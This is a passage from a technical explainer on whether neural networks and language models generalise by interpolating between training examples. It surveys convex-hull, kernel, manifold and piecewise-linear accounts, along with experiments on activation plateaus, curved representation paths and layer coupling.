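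In real data, the coordinates are not independent. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, for instance, so an image has far fewer independent chances to fall outside the range. If the data lay in a flat space of 20 dimensions, the calculation with 1,000 samples would give 96%, and the threshold for a ball would be about 50 samples.

But a low intrinsic dimension isn't enough for interpolation if the data lies on a curved surface. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, yet a new point on it is never inside the hull of other points on it, however many there are. Balestriero and colleagues found the same problem with a one-dimensional path that bent through many directions. The number of samples needed for interpolation depended on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the whole path. This is a problem for language models, whose representations may have about 20 intrinsic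 dimensions but spread over hundreds of straight directions. For a 256-dimensional ball, the threshold for interpolation is about 10^36 samples.

They also tested image representations from the network ResNet18. They kept a random selection of each representation's 512 coordinates and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Coordinates kept | MNIST | CIFAR | ImageNet |
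|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

In a transformer, normalisation makes the problem worse because it puts the inputs to each block on a sphere, which the learned scale then stretches. As on the circle, a new point on such a surface is almost never inside the convex hull of the others.

Image networks routinely give correct answers for inputs outside the hull, which refutes the claim that models generalise only inside it. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that this kind of interpolation is a poor guide to generalisation. Distance from the hull might still matter. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that all the test images it considered were outside the hull of the training images, but that the extrapolation was limited.

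### Averaging answers by similarity

Someone who calls a language model a sophisticated lookup system usually has similarity in mind. The earlier example with three stored representations is a simple case. In general, the prediction depends on the similarity K(x, x_i) between the new input x and each training input x_i, whose answer is y_i:

prediction = (K(x, x_1) y_1 + ... + K(x, x_n) y_n) / (K(x, x_1) + ... + K(x, x_n))

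The function K is called a kernel. The earlier example used a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls rapidly with distance. If no similarity is negative, the prediction lies within the range of the training answers.

To test this account, researchers have to choose the kernel and the space before looking at the results. That version of the account fails if a model reliably gets held-out cases right where the average gives the wrong answer. Parity, or whether a list of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones, is a good test because changing any single entry reverses the answer.

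Attention averages over the current prompt instead, but the two can look alike when the prompt contains solved examples. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proves that an attention layer built on a given kernel can perform one step of gradient descent using those examples. With two classes and scores that start at zero, each example raises the score of its own class in proportion to its similarity to the new input, and lowers the other score by the same amount. This is interpolation between examples in the prompt, which may be new to the model. The result doesn't explain how training produced weights that can do this.

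Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, makes a much broader claim about training examples. A kernel machine is a model of the form

f(x) = a_1 K(x, x_1) + ... + a_n K(x, x_n) + b

where b and the coefficients a_i are fixed numbers. Unlike the weights in an average, the coefficients can be negative and don't have to add up to one.

Domingos argues that deep networks effectively memorise their training data and match new inputs against it. The argument uses the gradient of a model's output for an input, which lists how much that output would change if each weight changed slightly. A training step on example x_i moves the weights along the gradient for x_i, so its effect on the output for another input x depends on the dot product of the gradients for x and x_i. Adding up these dot products over training gives what Domingos calls the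 path kernel. If the steps are infinitely small, the trained model's output for x is its initial output plus a contribution from each training example, equal to a coefficient times the path kernel for x and that example.

The formula is correct, but "similarity" has an unusual meaning here. If the model y = wx starts with w = 0 and is trained on a single example, x = 1 with the answer 2, w rises to 2. The model then gives 20 for x = 10, although the only answer it was trained on was 2. The gradient of the output with respect to w is x, so the dot product is 10 between the inputs 10 and 1 but only 1 between the input 1 and itself, which makes 10 more similar to 1 than 1 is to itself. Domingos points out that inputs far apart can be close in gradient space, like the peaks of a sine wave. So the theorem doesn't mean that a model can answer only questions that resemble its training data.

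Another problem is that the coefficients depend on the new input, as Domingos acknowledges, whereas those of an ordinary kernel machine do not. If the coefficients can change with every input, a weighted sum of similarities can produce any output. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) shows that only the rate at which the output changes during training is exactly a kernel machine. The kernel itself changes throughout training.

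*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removes the dependence on the new input for classifiers trained with the usual loss, and allows training steps of realistic size. It treats the logarithms of the probabilities as the model's output, which keeps the coefficients constant throughout training. But calculating the kernel requires gradients from every training step, so the network has to be trained first. In a small example with three classes, the kernel also gave confident predictions far from any training point, where the similarities in a Gaussian kernel would all be close to zero.

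The kernel is known in advance in one special case, when a network is extremely wide and starts from suitable random weights. Its gradients then hardly change during training, so the kernel stays fixed. This neural tangent kernel makes the network a real kernel machine. But *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that nothing happening inside such a network during training affects how it learns, so this "cannot be the crux of deep learning". *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) similarly points out that a fixed kernel leaves out the learning of new features. For transformers, *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) derives upper and lower limits on the error, but they match only if the weights stay close to their starting values.

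There is some evidence that a kernel can nearly stop changing later in training. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel between ten training points while a vision transformer made 800 passes through its data. The kernel changed sharply in the first 50 passes and hardly at all after about 200. A fixed kernel might therefore describe the rest of training quite well. But by then the network had already learned which inputs to treat as similar, which is what a theory of generalisation most needs to explain.

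Courtois and colleagues found that the path kernel helped them understand networks that solved simple tasks perfectly. On a harder task, recovering a shape from its outline, the network failed on inputs too different from its training data. They take this failure as a limit of kernel machines. But the model y = wx also has a path kernel, and it extrapolates without error if the true rule is y = 2x. The theorem also holds for a network trained on shuffled answers, which has nothing useful to generalise. The theorem describes how training examples affect a prediction, but not why the prediction is right.

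### Moving along a curved surface

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argues that natural data lies on a manifold, a surface within the space of possible inputs, and that deep networks learn to approximate this surface and interpolate along it. On this view, a new input is a point on the surface between inputs the network saw in training. He compares learning to uncrumpling a ball of paper, with each layer flattening the surface a little more.

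Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, gives the example of the locations of all the world's mobile phones, which are points in three-dimensional space but lie on the two-dimensional surface of the Earth. The midpoint of a straight line from London to Sydney is deep underground, where there are no phones, while the midpoint of a path along the surface is a place where there might be one.

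Chollet's sense of interpolation answers the convex hull objection. For example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on a circle around the origin. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), is off the circle, while the point halfway along the shorter arc between them is about (0.71, 0.71). That point is between them on the circle but outside their convex hull, which is the straight line segment joining them. So a network could interpolate in Chollet's sense while extrapolating in the sense of Balestriero and colleagues.

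Chollet thinks this limits deep learning as well as explaining its success, because it supports generalisation only to inputs fairly close to known ones. The account would be wrong if a model reliably gave correct answers far from the surface. To test this, researchers would have to find the surface using only the training data, because if they had seen the new input, they could always draw the surface through it. Even then, "between" isn't always well defined. Ord notes that a loop on a sphere divides it into two finite parts, and it isn't obvious which is the inside.

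Ord uses "hyperpolation" for generalising off the surface. In flat space, he defines interpolation as prediction inside the convex hull of the data. Extrapolation is prediction outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull, the smallest flat space that contains all the data. Hyperpolation is prediction outside the affine hull. If all the data lies on a line in a plane, any prediction off that line is hyperpolation.

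Suppose scientists measure a wave along the line y = 20 and find that it fits

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400))

Since 400 is 20², the simplest surface that gives this curve is cos(√(x² + y²)), a circular ripple. At the origin, 20 units from the nearest measurement, it predicts a height of 1, whereas copying the nearest measured point would give 0.41. Infinitely many other surfaces also fit, including a ripple centred on the opposite side of the line, so the prediction depends on preferring simple explanations. Ord accepts this, but points out that interpolation and extrapolation also depend on such preferences.

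The flat definition doesn't suit large models very well. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the affine hull of 4,097 points in general position is the whole space, so no point lies outside it. Ord therefore suggests a version for curved surfaces, where hyperpolation means leaving the data manifold.

The classification also depends on what counts as the data. A model that turns a photograph into a video predicts later moments from a single one, which is hyperpolation from that photograph. But its training data consisted of many complete videos, and Ord presumes it learned the skill mostly by interpolating and extrapolating from them.

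In 2024, Ord suggested that weak hyperpolation was limiting AI's creativity, and mentioned the apparent lack of new results in maths or science from general-purpose models. AI systems have since proved many new results in mathematics, so this evidence no longer holds.

### Joining flat pieces

A network made only of linear steps and ReLU functions is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into affine regions, and within each one the network multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. In this sense, a network interpolates by joining flat pieces, much as a graph can join data points with straight lines. This view comes from mathematicians who study ReLU networks. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) cites earlier proofs that deep networks can have exponentially more regions than shallow ones.

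The MLP block in the earlier toy model has one neuron, ReLU(x + y - 1), so there are two regions. Where x + y is less than 1, the block leaves (x, y) unchanged. On the other side of that line, the result of adding its output is

(0.5x - 0.5y + 0.5, x + 2y - 1)

The two formulas agree along the boundary line, so the output doesn't jump there. When two inputs are in the same region, their midpoint becomes the midpoint of their outputs. For example, (1, 1) and (3, 1) become (0.5, 2) and (1.5, 4), and their midpoint, (2, 1), becomes (1, 3). This doesn't hold for inputs on opposite sides of the boundary. The inputs (0, 0) and (2, 2) become (0, 0) and (0.5, 5), but their midpoint, (1, 1), becomes (0.5, 2) rather than (0.25, 2.5), the midpoint of the outputs.

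Transformers are only partly piecewise linear. Softmax and normalisation are curved functions, and many models replace ReLU with a smooth function. Ma and Wolfinger therefore divide a token's path into a piecewise-linear flow that depends only on the token itself and the movement that happens when attention brings in information from other tokens.

They describe the unembedding step exactly. It divides the final representation space into cells, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the model's top prediction is the token whose cell contains the representation. Let W_j be token j's unembedding vector and b_j a constant added to its logit, which is zero in most current models. The cell has a centre c_j and a weight ν_j:

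c_j = W_j/2

ν_j = b_j + |W_j|²/4

A representation z belongs to the cell with the smallest value of |z - c_j|² - ν_j. This expands to |z|² minus token j's logit, so the token with the highest logit always has the smallest value. Such a division of the space is a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram.

In the toy model, the centres for A, B and C are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (-0.5, 0), and each weight is 0.25. At the end point (0.5, 2), the squared distances minus the weights are 3.75, 2.25 and 4.75. B's value is the smallest, so the point is in B's cell. The unembedding vectors all have the same length, so each point is in the cell of its nearest centre. If the lengths differ, a token with a longer vector has a larger weight, and its cell can include points that are closer to another token's centre.

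This resembles choosing the nearest stored example, but the centres come from learned vectors, one for each token, rather than from training examples. Each cell is convex, so if two final representations give the same top token, every point on the straight line between them does too. Any unembedding matrix, even a random one, produces such cells, so their existence doesn't show that a model has learned anything. Ma and Wolfinger look for meaning in how the cells are arranged, and report that in Phi-2 the weights help separate broader terms from narrower ones around the word "Dogs".

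A ReLU network has affine regions by construction, so no experiment could refute that. Explaining generalisation requires a further claim, such as that a new input gets the right answer because it shares a region with training examples. That claim would be refuted if the network often answered correctly in regions with no training examples. Such regions are probably common, because an MLP block with 2,048 neurons can have far more regions than any training set has examples.

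### Leaving the training distribution

Jeremy Howard, who teaches the fast.ai course on deep learning, argued in a March 2026 interview that language models can't really go beyond their training distribution. His example was a C compiler that Claude had written in Rust, which he saw as a kind of average between existing compilers and existing Rust code. Howard doesn't think such combinations are trivial, and he says a model writes about 90% of his new code. But he also describes models suddenly failing to understand basic things when his research takes them somewhere new, and compares this to a fitted curve that shoots off wildly beyond its data.

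The comparison works on a two-dimensional graph, where it is easy to see where the data ends. It is much less clear in high dimensions, where new samples from the same distribution nearly always lie outside the convex hull of the old ones. So a model can handle points outside the hull without being able to handle points outside the distribution.

Howard's view also makes it hard to predict failures. If any abstract combination of existing texts counts as interpolation, it is hard to say what wouldn't count. Every realistic task is familiar in some ways and new in others, so when a model fails, one can always say that the task was outside its training distribution. But the cause might equally be missing information in the prompt, too little training on that skill or an unsuitable architecture.

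Successes are just as hard to classify. Marcotte and Bruna report that they used GPT-6 Astra to find ideas for difficult proofs, some of which needed tools from other fields. Howard could call this recombination because the tools already existed, while someone else could say it went beyond the data because the theorem was new. They can accept the same facts and still disagree unless they agree beforehand on what counts as outside the data.

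### Which accounts the layers could support

The training loss, rather than measurements of layers, shows whether a model fits its training data exactly. Measurements of layers can show whether a representation is inside the convex hull of others, but if nearly all representations are outside, their position won't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers could test the predictions of the remaining three accounts on the layers.

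| Account | What the layers would have to show | Prediction for new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging by similarity | At a layer chosen in advance, the answers of nearby training examples predict the model's answer | The model makes the same mistakes as the average, and retraining without the nearest examples changes its answer more than retraining without random ones |
| Moving along a manifold | A surface fitted only to training examples also passes close to the representations of new inputs | Outputs change gradually along the surface, and accuracy falls with distance from it |
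| Joining affine pieces | New inputs often share regions with training examples | Accuracy is higher in shared regions, and outputs change at a constant rate until they reach a boundary |

Of these, only averaging requires the answer to come from particular training examples. A model could satisfy the other two and still follow a general rule. For instance, y = 2x has a single affine region that covers every input, and its output changes smoothly everywhere. If the true rule is to double the number, it is right for every input. Smooth changes between representations would therefore be compatible with interpolation, but they couldn't rule out that the model had learned the rule.

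## What does the model do with points between two representations?

If a model smoothly blends the answers to familiar inputs, a representation halfway between those of two prompts should produce an output about halfway between the outputs for those prompts. Researchers test this by constructing such a representation and inserting it into the model.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in" instead of "very". For each prompt, they recorded the last token's representation after the first layer. Let these be A and B. They then ran the model on the first prompt again, replacing A with

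A + α(B - A)

where α ranges from 0 to 1. At α = 0.25, for instance, the inserted point is a quarter of the way from A to B. The rest of the model runs as usual. For 50 evenly spaced values of α, the researchers measured how far the output had moved:

d(α) = |F(A) - F(A + α(B - A))|

F(x) is the last token's final-layer representation when x replaces that token's representation after the first layer. Dividing d(α) by d(1) gives a curve that starts at 0 and ends at 1. The curve is a straight line if the output moves steadily from one end to the other.

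Measuring F instead of probabilities avoids mistaking a steady change in the representation for a jump. Suppose the final representation moved steadily from (10, 0) to (0, 10) in the earlier toy model. The curve of d(α) would be straight, but the probability of the first token would be 98% at α = 0.3, 88% at 0.4, 12% at 0.6 and 2% at 0.7, because softmax exaggerates the differences between large logits.

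### Flat stretches and sharp jumps

In Qwen2-0.5B, three pairs of dissimilar prompts gave curves that were flat near both ends, with a sharp jump in between. For three similar pairs, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curves were nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the space of representations contains stable regions, where small moves hardly change the output, and that dissimilar prompts lie in different regions. Other researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus.

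The "dissimilar" pairs seem to differ more in what comes next than in meaning. In one pair, someone picks up the phone to call either "her" or "him". These words are close in meaning, but the model's top prediction is "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him".

The researchers also tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The typical curve was steeper in larger models of both the Qwen2 and OLMo families. With random weights it was almost straight, and it grew steeper during training. Only the last token's representation changes in this test, so at α = 1 the model combines B with the earlier tokens of the first passage and doesn't produce the output for the second passage. This problem doesn't arise for pairs that differ only in their last word.

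In another test, they took a flat slice through three representations in OLMo-7B and coloured each point by which of the three outputs its own output most resembled. The colours blended smoothly before training, then formed solid patches whose borders sharpened as training continued. Some patches also seemed to split, so the steeper curves may reflect new regions as well as sharper borders.

Long training doesn't always produce a sharp boundary. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* describes a tiny model with four layers and 32 numbers in each representation. In three training runs, the model kept a broad boundary between two categories through 500,000 steps, while correctly classifying the prompts it had seen.

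Stable regions differ from the affine regions of the previous section. Qwen2's MLP blocks have gates, numbers that control how much each neuron contributes, and a gate changing sign is roughly like a ReLU neuron switching on or off. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer had a different sign at the end of the path than at the start, although the output usually made only one visible jump. This count underestimates the number of boundaries crossed, because it covers only one layer and misses gates that switched and then switched back. Two inputs can therefore get nearly the same output without sharing an affine region, so a shared affine region can't explain why the model treats them alike.

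Janiak and colleagues found similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and they don't explain the exception. However, da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured plateaus in Gemma-2-9B in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated representations instead of moving them along a straight line, so the exception may depend on the method or the version of Gemma. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports that representations in Gemma-2-2B mostly cluster by token, while those in Llama-3.1-8B cluster more by meaning. This difference might affect where the boundaries lie, but it doesn't explain why a model would have none.

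### How plateaus build up over the layers

In October 2025, researchers measured the curve after each of GPT-2 Large's 36 layers and found that every layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the jump a little steeper. When they inserted the points later in the model, fewer layers remained to act on them and the curve was smoother. Janiak and colleagues saw the same effect in Qwen2-1.5B when they inserted points after the seventh layer instead of the first.

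No single layer has to produce a sharp jump for this to happen. Suppose that s is a point's position along the line, from 0 to 1, and every layer changes it to

3s² - 2s³

The two ends and the midpoint stay where they are. A point at 0.3 moves to 0.22 after one layer, 0.12 after two and 0.04 after three, while a point at 0.7 moves to 0.78, 0.88 and 0.96. Close to the midpoint, each layer stretches distances by a factor of 1.5, so ten layers stretch them by a factor of about 58.

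To find out which blocks caused the plateaus, the researchers first replaced each attention block's output with its average over all the inserted points, so that it no longer varied along the path. The curve changed only slightly. When they did the same to the MLP blocks, the plateaus disappeared. Attention wasn't needed to produce the plateaus here, although it could have caused them, because softmax can turn a gradual change in scores into a sudden switch from one token to another.

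Normalisation wasn't needed either. A version of GPT-2 Large without it gave almost the same curves. That version was first trained with normalisation and then trained further without it, so normalisation could still have helped the plateaus to form.

The MLP blocks' Jacobians were largest at the jump, so a small move there changed the blocks' outputs the most. Neurons also switched on or off somewhat more often around that point. One visible jump may therefore be the combined effect of many small changes close together.

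### Points unlike anything the model produces

The first plateau experiments were on GPT-2 small. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) rotated real representations in random directions and found that the output hardly changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Vectors drawn at random from a normal distribution had no such plateau.

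They propose error correction as the explanation. Many researchers think that a model represents more features (such as "French" or "past tense") than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This is called superposition. Each active feature then produces a faint signal along the directions of many others, and the model has to ignore these signals to compute reliably. A commenter objected that superposition isn't needed to explain the results, and Heimersheim agreed that other kinds of error correction were possible.

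Heimersheim and Mendel also warned that the plateaus might only show that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution". Heimersheim has since given a more specific reason for concern. Suppose each representation is a sum of about 100 active features out of many thousands. The midpoint between two unrelated representations then contains up to 200 features, each at half strength, a combination that ordinary text may never produce. The model's response to the midpoint might therefore be poor evidence of how it handles a real input with an intermediate meaning.

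The plateaus do seem to depend on features that matter to the model. da Silva and Heimersheim derived a direction for gender, for example, from pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then turned representations towards mixtures of two such directions until the output left its plateau. In their model, this happens when

|x_1|^p + |x_2|^p = 1

where x_1 and x_2 are the displacements in the two directions, each divided by the displacement that would end the plateau on its own. If p is 2, only the overall size of the displacement matters. If p is greater than 2, the model is more sensitive to the separate directions than to their mixtures, as error correction would predict.

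The average p was 2.42 for directions based on contrasts like gender, and 2.03 for random ones. At 2.42, an equal mixture of two directions has to go only about 6% farther than either direction alone. The effect is small, but it appeared in six model families. A general reaction to unfamiliar vectors would probably not differ between meaningful and random directions in this way.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, tested whether the jumps depend on starting from real representations. They moved between pairs of points along circles around the origin, so the inserted vectors all had the same length. Between two real representations, the output changed slowly near both and quickly in the middle. Between two artificial ones with similar statistics, there was usually no fast stretch. The height of the barrier between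 the two points distinguished real pairs from artificial ones in about 94% to 99.6% of comparisons, depending on the test. Jumps therefore don't occur between every pair of points, though the points in the middle are artificial even when the endpoints are real.

The artificial representations also tended to shrink over the next few layers, while real ones grew moderately. After more layers, the artificial ones began to grow at a more normal rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model moving the artificial representations towards more natural regions, which they call attracting basins. They use "basin" to mean only a region where the layers stretch distances less than they do nearby. A basin need not pull every representation to the same point, so their results can fit with the earlier finding that middle layers preserve small differences.

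Moving a representation into another basin can change the model's behaviour. When Llama 3 8B Instruct answered "Why is the sky blue?", moving the representation of only the first response token into a basin associated with refusals made it refuse. The researchers also tried to make Llama 3.1 switch from English to Chinese. They compared moving every token's representation the same distance with moving each one to the point in the next basin where the output changed most slowly. On web text outside Wikipedia, the share of predictions that were clearly not Chinese was 8.2% with the fixed distance and 6.6% with the second method. Knowing where the basins were therefore helped, but a fixed distance worked nearly as well.

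### Blending two words

Some blends produce a much more gradual change. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) averaged the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" in different proportions and put the result into a question in place of the fruit's name. When asked whether the fruit was red, Llama 3 8B shifted smoothly from "yes" to "no". The model treated every mixture as a fruit.

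This doesn't contradict the plateau experiments. The two words are similar, and similar prompts gave nearly straight curves in those experiments too. Marro and colleagues also changed a word in the middle of the prompt, which could affect later tokens only through attention. And any function built from a transformer's usual operations is continuous, so even a sharp jump is a steep slope. For interpolation, it matters where the slope lies and which answers appear along it.

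For the most common colour of the blended fruit, some models predicted green in the middle, between red for apples and yellow for bananas. Marro and colleagues suggest that these models know of a fruit between the two. But a simple average of logits could give the same answer. Suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Bananas | 10% | 30% | 60% |
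| Average of probabilities | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Average of logits | 31% | 38% | 31% |

Green is the top answer in the last row because it is fairly likely for both fruits, whereas red and yellow are each unlikely for one of them. The model doesn't need a concept of an apple-banana to produce this. Blending can therefore give a sensible answer in the middle, even when that answer isn't the top one at either end.

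Marro and colleagues also tried to change how much of a word the model received by giving each token a duration, normally 1. They multiplied each token's attention weight by its duration before scaling the weights to sum to one. When asked how many fruits are mentioned in a sentence that repeats "apple" four times, Llama 3 8B usually answers 4. As the researchers shortened the durations of the four "apple" tokens, the answers 3, 2 and 1 appeared in turn. Across 200 counting tasks, the models gave 190% more distinct answers than they would have if duration had made no difference.

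Attention explains part of this. Suppose the sentence has four apple tokens and one other token, all with equal attention scores. The apples receive 80% of the attention at normal duration and 67% at half duration, which is the same share that two apples would receive at normal duration. A model that estimates quantity partly from attention would therefore estimate about two apples. It would be applying a learned counting method to an unusual input, so the intermediate answers don't have to be blends of stored examples.

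### Following a curve instead of a line

A straight line between two representations on a curve leaves the curve. For example, if the months of the year were evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint between January and July would be the centre, which is equally far from all twelve months. A path around the circle from January to July would pass through the months between them, such as February and March.

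*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares curved and straight paths between representations in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the model questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 representations for each correct answer. They fitted a smooth curve through the averages, then inserted points from the curve and from straight lines between the averages into the model. They did the same for months, letters and ages.

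Along the curve, the model's most likely answer passed through the neighbouring values in order. Along a straight line, probability often jumped between values that weren't neighbours, and near the middle the model sometimes gave most of the probability to unrelated tokens. On average, outputs along the lines were 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as those along the curves.

The researchers then chose a series of natural outputs and searched for representations that would produce them. The resulting paths were closer to the fitted curve than to a straight line. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the path, compared with 42% for the line. But for ages, the figures were 47% and 24%, so the curve only partly describes the representations that lead to natural answers.

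*The Shape of Beliefs* provides an example where the correct answer is known at every intermediate point. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B numbers drawn from a bell curve and found that it needed about 100 of them to predict the right distribution. When the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, was fixed at 100, the model's representations for means of 300 to 700 lay along a curve. The researchers then tried to move a representation from a mean of 300 to one of 500 without changing the spread.

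First they went halfway along the straight line towards the average representation for 700. The predicted mean reached 500, but the distribution became much too wide. Following the curve kept the spread close to 100. The wide distribution is what one might expect from blending answers. If the model simply averaged the probabilities for 300 and 700, the mean would be 500, but the standard deviation would be

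√(100² + 200²) ≈ 224

because half the predictions would come from a curve centred 200 below the mean and half from one centred 200 above it. The curved path therefore gives a real intermediate value, while the average of the two answers only has the right mean.

But the model may also produce wide distributions in normal use. When the numbers in the prompt suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, while its predicted spread rose and took about 300 tokens to return to the true value. So the model can leave the curve when the mean changes and the evidence is mixed.

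### Counting characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Anthropic researchers Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use in an everyday task, predicting line breaks in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the line has used and whether the next word will fit. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model could predict breaks in the right places at every width.

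For each character count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the representations after layer 2. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve with an intrinsic dimension of 1, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation.

Representing counts along a curve can help the model compare them. If the model represented each count as a number on a straight line, the dot product of 10 with 150 would be 1,500, but the dot product of 10 with itself would be 100. Attention would then match 10 more strongly with 150 than with 10. If the counts are instead vectors of equal length pointing in different directions, each has its largest dot product with itself.

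Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current character count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a certain offset. The match is then strongest when a particular number of characters remains in the line. Several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate of how many characters remain. The model combines this estimate with the length of the word it is about to predict.

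To test whether the model uses this curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions from an early layer. This greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. They also took a prompt whose current line had 42 characters, subtracted the average representation for 42 and added the average for another count. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether the model predicted a break. The inserted values were averages over real text, so the worry about unnatural points applies less to them than to the middle of a straight line.

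In principle, the same comparison would work for a line width and character count that had never appeared together in training. The model would then be applying a rule to the positions on two curves. But text with hard line breaks is common, so it would be hard to find combinations that Claude had certainly never seen.

### Distance along the curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer a theory of why a path along such a curve can have meaning. They assume that each value of a feature, such as a year or a colour, corresponds to one direction in the space, and that nearby values correspond to nearby directions. They also assume that, for values a small distance d apart, the cosine similarity of their directions is about

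1 - cd²

where c is a positive constant. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which comes to 2cd². A short step of size d in the feature therefore has length √(2c)d in the model's space. Adding up many such steps shows that the length of a path along the curve is √(2c) times the distance it covers in the feature. If c is 0.02, for example, the factor is 0.2, so ten years would take up a length of 2. The straight-line distance between the ends could be much shorter.

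Modell and colleagues tested this on the years from 1900 to 1999 in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. The years appeared in almost perfect order along a curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were farther apart than earlier ones. The researchers found a much better fit when they measured distance using the logarithm of 2019 (the year GPT-2 came out) minus the year.

On this scale, the last ten years of the range take up about 4.6 times as much of the curve as the first ten. The point halfway along the curve represents about 1970, not 1950. An intermediate point can therefore represent a real value other than the one a person would expect.

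The researchers chose the logarithmic scale after an evenly spaced one failed, so the logarithmic scale needs testing on other data. Dates and colours also formed loops, but those examples came from OpenAI's text-embedding-large-3, a model that turns whole texts into vectors, and the match with distances on the colour wheel was weak. The theory assumes that similar values have similar representations. It can explain how distances on the curve relate to distances between meanings, but not how training placed a new input at the right point.

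### Stored examples and intermediate values

Plateaus are evidence against steady blending along a straight line, but not against every kind of averaging. For instance, a lookup system could store one example at each end of a line of length 1, with the answers 0 and 1. If it averages the two answers, weighting each by e^(−10d²), where d is the distance to that example, it predicts 0.02 at α = 0.3, 0.5 at the midpoint and 0.98 at α = 0.7. This curve also has two plateaus with a jump between them, because the system mostly copies the nearer example. A model that had learned a rule for sorting inputs into two classes could produce the same curve.

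The prompts at the two ends aren't stored examples in this sense. Janiak and colleagues chose English books partly because they expected most language models to have been trained on them. But they didn't check whether the outputs depended on those passages, or whether other training text had a greater effect. The retraining test from the previous section could show whether a stable region depends on particular examples.

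Curved paths raise a different problem, because researchers usually fit them using the intermediate values. Wurgaft and colleagues' curve from Tuesday to Friday passes near the averages for Wednesday and Thursday because those averages helped determine its shape. A stricter test would leave out Wednesday, fit the curve to the other days and see whether the model still gave Wednesday at the right point.

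Sarfati and colleagues come closer to such a test with linear probes, simple classifiers that identify the mean from a representation. They could estimate the probe for a mean of 350 from the probes for 300 and 400, without training it separately. This supports the idea that representations of nearby values are smoothly related. But the model had almost certainly seen numbers around 350 in training, so the result doesn't show how it handles unfamiliar values.

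Wurgaft and colleagues also studied an arrangement that the model had to learn from the prompt. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long list of words from a random walk between neighbouring squares. The model's representations came to form a curved version of the grid. Moving along one direction of this surface changed the predicted column but hardly affected the row, and moving along the other did the reverse. The words had no such positions in the training data, so the model must have learned the intermediate squares from the prompt.

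## Do geometric measurements predict how well a model generalises?

Moving a representation along a curve can show how a model uses that curve, but not whether the curve helps the model with new inputs. To find that out, researchers have to compare models or change a model's geometry. A geometric measurement might correlate with test results in the models already studied, and it might also predict the results of other models. Changing the geometry might also change the results, which would be stronger evidence because it would suggest that the geometry is part of the cause. A measurement can pass one of these tests and fail another. For instance, children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading ability and would predict it in a new group of children, because both increase with age, but giving children bigger shoes wouldn't improve their reading.

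### Coupling between layers

Aubry and colleagues tested more than 30 language models for a correlation between generalisation and how similarly different layers respond to small changes in their input. For each layer, they computed the Jacobian of the layer update and found its leading singular vectors, the paired input and output directions with the most stretching. Two layers are coupled if their leading directions match.

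To compare layer l with layer m, let J_l be layer l's Jacobian. The columns of V_m are layer m's K leading input directions, and the columns of U_m are the matching output directions. The researchers compute

A = U_m^T J_l V_m

If the directions match perfectly, A equals S_l, a diagonal matrix of layer l's K largest stretch factors, s_1 to s_K. The coupling score is

coupling = 1 - |A - S_l| / (s_1 + ... + s_K)

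where |A - S_l| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

For example, suppose K = 1 and layer l turns any change along (1, 0) into a change twice as large along (0, 1), and removes any change perpendicular to (1, 0). If layer m has the same leading directions, A is 2 and the coupling is 1. If layer m's input direction is 60 degrees away from (1, 0), A is 1 and the coupling is 0.5. At 90 degrees, the coupling is 0.

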